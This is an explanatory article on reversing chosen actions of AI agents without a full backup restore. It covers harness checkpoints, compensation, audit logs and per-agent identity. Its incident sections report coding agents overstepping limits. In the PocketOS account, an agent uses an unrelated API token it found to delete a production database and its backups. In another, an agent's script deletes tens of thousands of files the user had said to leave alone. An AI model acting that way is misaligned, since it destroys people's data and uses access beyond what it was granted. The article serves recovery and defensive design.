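# Undoing an AI agent's mistakes without rolling back the whole system

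## What it means to undo an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on other systems through tools, often taking many steps in a row without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write code, update customer records and change server settings. When an agent makes a mistake, somebody has to repair the file or database it changed. The usual remedy is to restore a backup, which returns the whole system to an earlier state and discards whatever people and other programs have done since. Selective undo instead reverses chosen actions of the agent and keeps everyone else's changes.

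### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, to do something such as edit a file or change a row in a database. A program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model uses the result to write its next call, and this repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or somebody stops it.

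The harness is the software that surrounds the model and runs these calls. It also keeps the model's context (the instructions and the results so far). It may save copies of files so that the user can restore them, and ask a person to approve risky calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose harness logs every file the agent creates, modifies or deletes through its tools, so that the user can undo a change with a single command.

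Unless the harness requires approval, this loop doesn't wait for a person to read or type, and a single call can change thousands of records. Rehan Jalil, president of products and technology at the backup company Veeam, told theCUBE, a technology trade video channel, that a person reads one file at a time, while an agent can read about a hundred. A business agent may also work in the accounts, the customer database and the email system at once.

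An agent needs an account to get into any of these systems, and it often shares one with a person or another program. A coding agent that a developer starts on her own machine usually runs with her login. An agent that updates a shop's catalogue may use the same database account as the shop's website. The database then records which account made a change but not whether a person, the website or the agent was using it, so anyone who wants to reverse only the agent's changes must first work out which ones they are. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a small survey in which eleven of 25 technology and security leaders acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across systems. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC offers a partial solution in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* He recommends leaving critical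 steps such as database updates to a fixed script with its own specified credentials, which can record what it changed and when.

Borrowed accounts also tend to give agents more access than the task requires. SiliconANGLE's *Veeam’s big pivot on display at VeeamON 2026* (2026) repeats Veeam's claim that 97% of agents have excessive privileges. Veeam sells a remedy for this problem, so the figure deserves some caution.

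### Backups and full restores

A snapshot is a record of a system's data at one moment. Storage systems can usually take one in seconds because they keep the old blocks of data instead of copying everything. A backup is a copy stored apart from the original so that it survives if the original is lost. In a full restore, the operator replaces the current data with a saved copy, which returns the whole system or database to an earlier state. After an error, the natural choice is the last known good state, which is the most recent saved copy that the operator believes predates the damage.

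Many databases support point-in-time recovery, which lets an operator restore the database to a moment between backups. The database writes every change to a log as it happens. To recover, the operator loads an older copy and replays the log onto it up to a chosen moment, such as one second before the error. The restored database lacks every change made after that moment, no matter who made it.

Operators judge a recovery by two measures. The recovery point is how much recent work the recovery loses, and the recovery time is how long it takes. Companies set targets for both. Fugate (2026), in notes on a Veeam presentation at the RSAC security conference, imagines an AI assistant that is asked to reduce storage costs and responds by lengthening the recovery-point target from 24 hours to seven days. The two measures are largely independent. Anand Eswaran, Veeam's chief executive, says the company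 has cut its customers' recovery times from hours to about two minutes, but a two-minute restore from a day-old copy still loses a day of work.

The presenters Fugate heard sorted disasters into three generations. After a fire or a hardware failure, the operator restores the latest copy. After a break-in, nobody knows at first which copies predate the intruder, so the team must check the data before restoring it. After an agent's error, recovery has to be specific as well as fast, because the error usually leaves the system running, whereas a fire stops it. People keep working, and by the time they discover the error, the database holds legitimate changes that no earlier copy contains and that a full restore would destroy.

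### Reversing only the agent's part

Programmers built selective undo for shared editing before there were AI agents. It lets a user take back an old operation and keep the newer ones, whereas ordinary undo in a text editor takes back the last operation, then the one before it. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, intuitively defines the result of selective undo as what "would have happened" if the operation had never occurred but all the subsequent ones still had.

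*EvoUndo* (2026) tests whether a recovery method can undo one change to a system after a second, legitimate change has altered it further. To pass, the method must remove the effects of the first change, preserve those of the second, and leave everything else unchanged. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 trials. This was inevitable, because every trial included a legitimate change made after the snapshot, but it shows how the goal differs from that of a backup, since even a perfect copy of the old state counts as a failure.

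The definition is hard to apply when people or programs have acted since the agent did. If a colleague has already corrected one of the agent's wrong entries by hand, undoing the agent's write should change nothing, as *Baseline* notes for any value that somebody has since overwritten. Dependent effects, the changes that someone or something else made because of what the agent did, are harder to handle. *AI Resilience Part 5*, from the backup company HYCU, describes an agent that wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity. The quarterly forecast recalculates, and another program reassigns staff based on it, while the account executive adds notes from a customer meeting to the same record. Restoring the old record may erase her notes, and correcting the record alone may leave the forecast and the staffing plan wrong. HYCU concludes that recovery should start from what ought to be true now. That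 is a fair objection to any undo that reverses only the agent's own writes, but deciding what ought to be true requires human judgement that no log can supply.

Undoing many actions also requires a before-image, which is a copy of exactly what the action will change, saved before it runs. Once a command has deleted a database, for example, no opposite command can rebuild the contents. *CoAgent* (2026), which covers systems in which several agents work side by side, therefore has each tool save what its reversal will need before it acts. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) stresses that permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake can be undone.

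If an agent acted for only seconds, the industry's proposal is to reverse what it did in those seconds and leave everything else alone. The framing in seconds goes back at least to 24 February 2026, when Veeam (2026) announced its product Agent Commander. Eswaran told theCUBE that day that fixing "a ten-second mistake" with traditional backup means unwinding 24 hours and losing that day's legitimate business. He spoke of undoing "those five seconds" in SiliconANGLE's *Why trusted data is becoming the critical control point for enterprise AI* (2026), and in May he told Veeam's conference, "You cannot roll back the enterprise". Jalil compares the problem to fixing one bad sentence in a long document, which a writer would do without going back two versions.

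The slogan is imprecise because customers and staff also write to the system during the agent's five seconds, and their changes should stay. Selective undo reverses a set of actions by one agent, so it depends on knowing who did what.

Backup companies began to take up the idea in August 2025, when Rubrik announced Agent Rewind in *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025). Researchers also worked on it in 2025 and 2026. SagaLLM (2025) and STRATUS (2026), both summarised in *POLAR* (2026), are systems for reversing or offsetting agents' actions. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviews recovery in 50 harnesses and runtimes.

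### Cancelling, checkpoints and compensation

Cancelling a running task prevents further tool calls but does not undo those that have already finished. Bartak (2026) notes in *“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen* that a stop request cannot recall a message already sent. A call still in progress when the task is cancelled may or may not have taken effect. Bartak recommends that the software keep showing this uncertainty, check with the service that sends the message, and block automatic retries until the outcome is clear.

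A checkpoint is a saved state of an agent's files, and sometimes of its conversation and memory, that can be restored later. Restoring one may also revert changes that the agent didn't make, so it is not always a selective undo. Amazon's coding tool Kiro saves only the files that its agent modified, but Kiro's *Never lose your way* warns that restoring a checkpoint reverts each of those files completely, including edits by the user or another tool. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a broader checkpoint that includes the project's files, the conversation and the connected databases.

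A checkpoint may also cover too little. In Anthropic's agent toolkit, file checkpoints track changes the agent makes through the dedicated editing tools, but not those it makes by running shell commands. If the agent overwrites a file from the command line, restoring a checkpoint may not undo the damage. Returning the agent to an earlier state also doesn't reverse changes it made to business records elsewhere.

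Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. In a refund, the standard case, the customer gets the money back, and both the payment and the refund stay on the books. Compensation suits external effects, those outside the systems the operator can restore, such as a card payment or an email. Database researchers developed the method in 1987 under the name "sagas". *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long piece of work into small transactions, each with an operation that can compensate for it, and runs those operations as needed if the work fails partway. The offsetting action can itself fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so compensation needs its own safeguards. Some effects can be offset only poorly. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, who cannot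 unread it.

### Three lengths of time

The term "five-second mistake" refers only to how long the agent acted. That duration partly determines how many actions there are to find and reverse. In one database deletion that Eswaran cites, it was nine seconds.

How long an error goes unnoticed matters at least as much as how long the agent spent making it. Rubrik says that agents' errors often stay hidden until a forecast stalls or sensitive data is affected. Meanwhile, people keep adding work, some of it to the records the agent damaged, and other programs act on the wrong values. A five-second error that staff discover after a week can be much harder to undo than a ten-minute error they catch at once.

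Eswaran contrasts ten seconds, the time the agent spent acting, with 24 hours, the work that a full restore would lose. These are different quantities, and recovery time is a third, which can be long even when the error was short. The team has to identify the agent's changes, decide what to do where somebody has since edited the same record, carry out the reversal and check the result. Meanwhile, the team must either close the system, which stops business, or leave it open while more later work arrives.

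### An invented example

In this invented example, a shop's database receives 20 legitimate writes a minute, including orders, stock counts and changes of address. A program backs up the whole database every night at 02:00. At 14:00 an agent puts wrong prices on 900 records in 40 seconds. The shop stays open, and staff notice the wrong prices at 15:00.

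## Where restoring the last known good state falls short

A full restore works well when the damage covers most of a system, somebody knows when it began, and little has happened since. An agent's error often meets none of these conditions. Restoring the last known good state then discards later work and replaces far more data than the agent damaged. The time of that last good state may be unknown or differ between records. A restore also doesn't reverse external effects such as card payments, and the agent may have deleted the backups too if it had access to them.

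### Later work

If the shop's staff notice the wrong prices at 15:00 and restore the 02:00 copy, they lose 13 hours of work. At 20 legitimate writes a minute, that is 13 × 60 × 20 = 15,600 writes. Point-in-time recovery to just before 14:00 loses only the last hour's work, which is 60 × 20 = 1,200 writes, including about 13 that arrived during the agent's 40 seconds. Even the better restore therefore discards 1,200 legitimate writes to repair 900 records.

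The two methods differ by 14,400 writes, the work done between the backup and the error. That difference stays the same however late the staff notice. What grows is the loss common to both methods, because neither keeps anything written after 14:00. If the shop trades at the same pace day and night, it loses this many legitimate writes:

| Staff notice the error after | Restoring the 02:00 copy | Point-in-time recovery |
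|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14,420 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 15,600 | 1,200 |
| 1 day | 43,200 | 28,800 |
| 1 week | 216,000 | 201,600 |

If staff notice the wrong prices within a minute, point-in-time recovery loses 20 writes and is probably simpler than picking out the agent's changes. After a week, it loses almost as many writes as restoring the nightly copy. More frequent backups wouldn't help, since any backup made after 14:00 contains the wrong prices. If the shop stays open during a two-hour recovery, customers and staff add another 2,400 writes to the database that the shop is about to replace.

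Some lost writes are harder to replace than others, so the number lost doesn't measure the damage. An employee can repeat a lost stock count, but nobody at the shop can re-enter an order if only the customer knew what was in it. Experiments have shown that a restore can erase later edits, but they haven't measured how much harm that does.

The objection doesn't apply if nobody has written anything since the error. That may be true of a test database, or of a website that changes once a month. It is also true of a database the agent deleted, because nobody can add records to it. In such cases a full restore may be the better choice.

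### Restoring more than the agent damaged

The agent changed only the price in 900 records, but a full restore replaces every table in the database, including orders, addresses and stock counts. If the shop could restore only its price table to 14:00, it would keep the later orders and addresses and lose only the legitimate price changes made since. How much later work the shop loses therefore depends on how much of the database the operator restores, as well as how far back.

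Operators often have little choice about how much to restore at once, because that depends on the backup product. At the cloud hosting company Railway, a backup covers a whole volume, which is storage that a hosted program uses like a disk. To restore a backup, Railway connects a new volume made from it in place of the current one and restarts the service on the old data.

Restoring the last known good state doesn't suit small errors. In *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a developer reports that faulty code deleted rows from one table, a ledger of customers' credits. No agent was involved. The developer tried to rebuild the ledger from purchase records but recovered only one row, then asked whether Railway could restore an older version of the volume to a separate location so that the missing rows could be merged into the live database.

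In the forum thread *Need data from manual backup*, a Railway employee offers another customer something similar. The employee would restore a backup into a new database, leaving the live one unchanged, and the customer would then reconcile the two.

In the shop, staff could use point-in-time recovery to build a second database as it stood just before 14:00, then copy the 900 old prices from it into the live one. They would lose no orders, because they would not be overwriting the live system with a full backup. They would still have to know which 900 records the agent changed, and whether a colleague had since corrected any of them. For an operator who saved no before-images, the backup may be the only source of the old values.

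### Finding the last good moment

The shop example gives the time of the error, but real staff would know at 15:00 only that some prices were wrong. If they guessed that the error began at 14:00:20 and restored the database to that point, it would still contain 450 wrong prices, assuming the agent worked at a steady pace. If they chose 13:00 to be safe, they would lose another 1,200 legitimate writes. The database's log can show when the agent's changes began only if the agent had its own database account.

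Point-in-time recovery restores every record to the same moment, which suits a short burst of damage better than errors spread over hours. Suppose an agent tries to correct customers' addresses, one a minute from 09:00 to 12:00, and gets them all wrong. The first of the 180 records was good until 09:00 and the last until almost noon, so no single moment is right for all of them. Restoring to 09:00 removes every error but also discards three hours of other people's work. Restoring to 10:30 saves half of that work but leaves 90 wrong addresses.

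Restoring is worse if the agent got most of the addresses right. It would discard the correct ones along with the mistakes, and somebody would have to do the job again.

Restoring the wrong backup can also delete better ones. According to Railway's documentation, restoring a backup removes any newer backups. Railway keeps the replaced volume, so the data from just before the restore still exists. But an operator who restores Monday's backup and then realises that Wednesday's was clean may no longer be able to restore Wednesday's.

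### Payments and messages

Between 14:00 and 15:00, customers place orders and pay by card. The orders are stored in the shop's database, but the card company records the payments in its own systems, so restoring the database to 14:00 erases the orders without reversing the charges. If one write in twenty is a new order, 60 customers have paid for goods, and the shop has no record of what to send them. Some of them bought items at the wrong price, and the restore has deleted the rows that show how much each one overpaid or underpaid.

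Neither a full restore nor selective undo can reverse a card charge or recall a confirmation email. But selective undo keeps the shop's record of what it sold during that hour, which a full restore destroys. Staff need that record to ship the goods, refund the overcharges and apologise to the right people. Without it, they can rebuild the orders only slowly and by hand, from the card company's list and copies of the emails.

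### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage their reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The date of the deletion comes from Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

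The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes before customers see them. When it ran into a login credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. To do that it needed an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to another company's service, and it found one in an unrelated file.

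Crane writes that he had created this token only to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send such commands, to delete the volume that held the live database. The API carried out the request without requiring confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway kept each volume's backups in the volume itself, so the request deleted the backups too. According to the company's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against losing the volume. Crane calls that fact "buried" and reports that the newest backup he could still use was three months old.

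He restored it, and his customers ran into most of the problems described above. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Every reservation and new signup from the past three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, the payment processor. Rental firms that had joined PocketOS in those three months were missing from its database, but Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected fixing that mismatch alone to take weeks.

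Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's figure of more than 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By the time he published his account, the rental firms were working again, with large gaps in their records.

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The wait was two days, according to Computing. By then the rental firms had presumably made new entries in the three-month-old copy, so somebody would have had to merge these with the recovered database.

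Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers can schedule their own backups, and Railway also makes "disaster backups" for everyone and stores them offsite in case a data centre burns down or the hardware fails. Abdelwahab writes that the agent's request made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems. This seems to conflict with the documentation, which states that the backups are deleted. If he is right, the three-month-old backup was only the newest one Crane could find, and newer ones may still have existed.

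The two men also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has complete power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower ones, including some that work in only one project, but concedes that its token page didn't make clear which to choose. Computing reports that many users on X blamed PocketOS, which they thought had been careless to give an agent critical work. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, quotes Crane's answer to critics who thought he had given the agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it".

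### A delayed delete and an independent copy

Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that it now delays API volume deletions by 48 hours too. Abdelwahab says it also delays deleting the backups.

That delay would have made the agent's error easy to undo. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. Under the 48-hour rule, he could have cancelled the deletion himself until Sunday afternoon and recovered the database with every reservation in it. Programmers call this kind of deletion a soft delete, and cancelling one is the simplest form of selective undo. The service marks the data as deleted and hides it, but removes it only when the period ends.

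However, delaying deletions protects only against deletions. In the shop, the agent overwrote 900 prices and deleted nothing, so a delay would not have helped. The delay also expires, so a volume that nobody misses for three days is lost. And the delay helps little if the token used to delete a volume can also be used to shorten the delay.

PocketOS had no such delay, but it recovered from a full copy that the agent's request had not destroyed. Abdelwahab doesn't identify the copy, but it most likely came from the offsite disaster backups. Railway made these for fires and hardware failures, and they would have survived the agent's request because they were stored elsewhere. Once the volume was gone, no record of the agent's actions could have replaced them.

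The episode is a poor example of a restore that discards later work, because nobody could write to the deleted database. The problem was that the copy Crane restored first was three months out of date. With a copy from Friday morning, he would have lost only a few hours of bookings.

He also had no way of knowing that a better copy existed, or when he would get it. He demands, among other changes, that providers store backups well away from the data they protect and publish commitments on how quickly they will recover a customer's data. Relying on a provider's emergency copies is still risky. A later customer, docrocket-mad, accidentally deleted the tables of a live database without having scheduled any backups. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad cited Abdelwahab's post and asked Railway for the same rescue. In an earlier case, Railway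 itself had damaged a volume, and its disaster recovery produced a copl with data only up to 24 April, while the customer, jsj3473, needed data up to 24 June.

To protect against losing a volume, Railway's documentation instead recommends a logical dump, which is a file containing the database's exported contents. A customer can keep that file with another company, under a login the agent has never had.

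Selective undo, like restoring from a backup, requires keeping recovery data out of the agent's reach. If an agent deletes the log of its actions or the before-images, the operator can't use them to reverse anything. The risk that an agent will reach the backups therefore doesn't favour one method over another.

### Three incidents in autumn 2026

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported on 25 September that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had allegedly deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The story's only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was working on software that analyses historical data on stock options, and had told the agent to copy the files it needed, test its fixes on the copies and leave the originals alone.

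The agent completed ten tasks successfully. During the eleventh, it cleared out an old test area to rebuild it. The area contained 614 Windows folders that held no files and only pointed to folders elsewhere on the computer, where the live files were. The cleanup script followed these pointers and deleted roughly 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. According to the French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the script itself.

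The project was in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Git can normally restore deleted files without changing the others. But it keeps the stored versions on the same computer as the project unless the programmer also sends them elsewhere, and the agent had deleted the stored versions too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents, so the developer needed a copy on another machine or drive.

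William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier. In early November he asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox, which syncs folders on a person's devices with online copies. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, credits Dropbox's version history, which the agent couldn't reach.

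The distinction matters because a syncing service copies deletions as well as edits. Without the history, Dropbox might have removed the notes from the online copy too. Version history also avoids most of the faults of a full restore, because a user can return each damaged file to its last good version and keep later changes to all the others. Of the three recoveries, Baude's comes closest to selective undo, although a legitimate edit made to a damaged file after the agent's error would still have to be handled separately.

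The third case turned out not to involve an agent. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the whole edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the claim and noted that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of any AI. Some foreign outlets repeated the story anyway.

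TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The channel's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed. The case is therefore not evidence about agents, but it does show that an operator relying on a full restore may discover only after a loss that the backup doesn't work.

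Neither a restore nor a selective undo could bring back the edited episodes. The raw footage survived, so the producers could make the season again, but they would have to repeat many hundreds of days of work, according to Aftonbladet's sources. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the original premiere date as 22 November. TV4 has postponed the premiere to 2027.

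## Recording actions so that they can be reversed

Before the agent starts work, an operator who wants selective undo must arrange to save the old value of everything the agent changes and to record that the agent changed it.

### A sufficient log entry

Suppose the shop's agent misplaced a decimal point and divided 900 prices by ten. To reverse one of those changes, staff would need an entry like this:

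| Field | Entry for one product | Use in an undo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | catalogue-agent, session 3107, tool call 12 | Finding everything the agent changed in the same run |
| Object | Price of product 4417 | Finding the row to repair |
| Before-image | €24.99 | Restoring the old price |
| Value written | €2.50 | Checking whether the agent's price is still there |
| Version of the row | 7 before, 8 after | Detecting later edits, even those that left the price the same |
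| Time | 14:00:12 | Putting changes in order |
| Confirmed outcome | The database saved the change | Leaving out calls that failed |

Checking the version number catches a case that checking the price alone would miss. A colleague might notice the €2.50 at 14:30, decide to keep it for a clearance sale and save the record again. The price would still be the one the agent wrote, but the row would now be at version 9. An undo that compared only prices would overwrite her decision.

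The harness should save the old price and the intended new one before it makes the change, then add the outcome and the new version number once the database confirms them. If the connection fails in between, staff can find the entries without an outcome and check those products by hand. The harness should also lock the row while it reads the old price and writes the new one, so that a colleague can't change the price in between and leave the saved old price out of date.

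The log needs one entry for each changed record, not one for each tool call. An agent can change a hundred prices with a single database command, which the harness may log as one call, but undoing it requires all hundred old prices.

Rajeev, who told IT Brew that fixed scripts should handle critical steps, wants each script to create an "undo file" with either the original state or the exact inverse operation. The original state is safer because an inverse operation may not restore the original value. For example, if a script divides €24.99 by ten, the database rounds the result from €2.499 to €2.50, and multiplying that by ten gives €25.00.

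### Audit logs without the old value

Audit logs can omit the old value, and some omit the new one too. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. In the shop, such a log might show that the agent called the price-update tool at 14:00:12, but not the product or the price.

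From the arguments, staff could see that the agent set product 4417 to €2.50, and could list all 900 products, but they still wouldn't have the old price of €24.99. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, wouldn't supply the old value either. Zhao's sample log entries use hashes to identify email attachments. An operator can use a hash to prove which file an agent sent, but can't rebuild the file from it.

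*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that audit and rollback fail together unless the system records, when it stores a value, where the value came from and how to recover it. Without that record, a reviewer can later inspect only the current value.

Regulation is unlikely to make companies keep the records needed to reverse an agent's actions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. According to Zhao, that duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could presumably also comply without saving before-images, which are copies of data as it was before a change.

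### Telling the agent's changes from everyone else's

Saved old values are of little use if a shared account makes it unclear who made each change. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that every later log will be unclear in the same way.

If the shop's agent shares a database account with the website, reversing everything the account did during the 40 seconds the agent was running would probably remove some customers' orders too. Staff could reverse just the price changes, since the website doesn't set prices. They couldn't do the same for stock counts, because both the agent and the website may change them.

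An extra log doesn't always show who took an action. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao treats the sender as unknown until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who or what sent the email.

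Each agent should have its own identity, so that the log shows which agent took each action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a persistent identifier linked to a named owner, and advises against letting agents use shared credentials or those of the person they work for. If one agent serves several people, the log must also record whom each task was for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes credentials that name both the person who authorised the work and the agent that did it. An existing token format already has a field for the acting party. The log also needs a session number, because an agent with its own account may run dozens of tasks a day, of which only one went wrong.

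### Copying files before each edit: Claude Code

The simplest way to save a before-image of a file is to copy it just before the agent's editing tool changes it. Claude Code does this, and Anthropic's *Checkpointing* describes how the feature worked in late October 2026. Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each prompt that starts a turn (one user request and the agent's work in response). The user can go back by picking an earlier prompt from a menu and restoring the files, the conversation or both.

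Claude Code saves a checkpoint for each prompt rather than each edit, so if the agent makes ten edits in one turn and only the third is wrong, restoring the checkpoint reverses all ten. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes the copies about 30 days after the session last saved a checkpoint, but the user can change that period.

The main gap is shell commands, the typed instructions an agent can use to run any program on the computer. If the agent has already changed a file with its editing tools, restoring a checkpoint also reverses any changes that later shell commands made to it. But if only shell commands changed the file, Claude Code has no copy and leaves it as it is. Checkpoints would probably have held few of the 48,218 files that a script allegedly deleted in September, because the agent wasn't supposed to edit the originals.

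When a main agent starts a helper agent, or subagent, for part of a task, restoring a checkpoint reverses the subagent's edits only in files the main agent had already edited. The one exception is for certain packaged instructions that run during the user's own turn. Claude Code also doesn't normally capture edits that the user makes in another program or that a second session makes at the same time.

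Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, restoring a checkpoint could alter files in places the user didn't expect, according to Anthropic, because the restore wrote and deleted through links (folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere). Claude Code now skips links and counts how many paths it skipped.

### Operation logs and hidden Git repositories

OpenDev, the coding agent with a single-command undo, records changes in two ways, one of which is an operation log. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, each log entry holds the type of operation, the file's path, the time, a unique identifier and the file's earlier content. The undo command reverses the latest operation by deleting a file the agent created or restoring one it changed or deleted.

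The log in memory holds 50 operations and drops the oldest first. After an agent has edited 60 files, the user can no longer use it to undo the first ten edits. The entries also lack the content that the agent wrote, so they don't show whether the user has edited a file since. Undo starts with the latest operation, so a user can't reverse an earlier one without first undoing everything after it.

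The operation log misses whatever shell commands do, such as an installer rewriting the project's list of required packages. For these changes OpenDev keeps a hidden Git repository, separate from the user's own. It works as follows:

1. At each step in which the agent modifies files, OpenDev records the project's files in the hidden repository and saves an identifier for that snapshot.
2. When the user asks for an undo, OpenDev compares the current files with the snapshot.
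3. It restores the files that differ.

The hidden repository catches more changes than OpenDev's operation log, which misses those made by shell commands. Unlike the log, though, it doesn't identify which edits are the agent's, so a restore presumably also reverts any edits the user made after the snapshot. The repository also skips files that the project tells Git to ignore, and a scheduled cleanup removes its data after seven days.

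Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, combines a hidden repository with a record of what the agent wrote. The company's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that after each successful edit by its file tools, Hermes saves a hash of the file's new contents. During a rollback, it computes the hash again. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the file since, and Hermes restores the old version. If they differ, Hermes treats the file as edited by the user, leaves it alone and lists it. The hash is similar to the "value written" field in the shop's log, but it takes less space than a second copy of the file.

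However, under that rule Hermes would also treat a file as the user's work if the agent had changed it again with a shell command. To undo that change, the user would have to choose the full restore, which also overwrites edits the user made by hand. If Hermes has no hashes for the project yet, it does a full restore automatically.

Hermes also takes a snapshot before any shell command on its list of destructive commands, such as those that delete or move files. Such a list is always incomplete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can delete a file with several standard commands or with a line of Python. Hermes leaves out files larger than 10 megabytes and folders with more than 50,000 files, and its checkpoints are off unless the user enables them.

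Another way to isolate an agent's changes is to take snapshots of the files just before and just after it edits them. Tracybot, a tool that links code to the prompts that produced it, does this with hidden Git snapshots of the developer's files (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026, *Tracybot*). The difference between the two snapshots should contain only the agent's changes, provided nobody else saves a file in between. This assumption is reasonable when a developer works alone, but poor when several people share a folder.

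Any method based on Git is limited because, as Zhong and colleagues note, Git misses files outside the project and those the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. They studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases of demonstrated harm or attack where the outcome was known, 40% were unrecoverable and 31% were easy to recover from. In another 17% the loss was partial, for example because the user hadn't yet committed the latest work to Git. A hidden repository helps with uncommitted work because it doesn't depend on the user remembering to save a version.

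### Copy-on-write snapshots

A file system, the part of the operating system that stores files, can record changes no matter which tool or command makes them. Fast snapshots can use a method called copy-on-write, which writes changed data to a new location and leaves the old blocks in place.

Some file systems have offered such snapshots for years, but Zhong and colleagues find them a poor fit for agents. A snapshot mixes the changes of every program and person who used the folder, and restoring a whole file system may discard the user's own unrelated work. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, which tracks an agent's session separately:

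1. The agent runs its commands inside a special view of the computer's files. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and directs the changes to the copy.
2. For each creation, deletion or renaming, and for the first change to a file, YoloFS adds an entry to a journal. The entry records where the path's contents were before the change, which serves as a before-image without a second copy.
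3. After each command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal, so that the agent can inspect what the command did and return to the state before it.
4. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can do neither.

This approach captures shell commands, scripts and files outside the project. It suits work that can wait for review, such as writing code, but the shop's website couldn't sell from prices still waiting in a separate view.

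File snapshots can also omit details. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a research system and not Rubrik's similarly named product, reports that the system's snapshots leave out empty folders, most file permissions and Git's own data. The system copies Git's data separately for projects in subfolders, but not for a project at the top of the workspace. Rewinding a top-level project therefore restores its files but leaves the agent's commits in Git's history.

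### Database change logs

For business records, the database is usually the best place to capture changes, because every program's writes pass through it. One method uses a trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes. The trigger copies the old row into a history table in the same transaction as the change, so the database saves both or neither.

A trigger doesn't by itself record which agent session made the change, so the harness has to pass the session number to the database with each command. The history table also needs protection, because a command that deletes the whole database also deletes the table.

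The database's log for point-in-time recovery is another source of old values, but it may not contain them, because replaying changes forward requires only the new ones. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, leaves most old values out of its change stream unless an administrator enables them for each table. An operator should check this setting before relying on the log, because changing it later won't bring back values the database never recorded.

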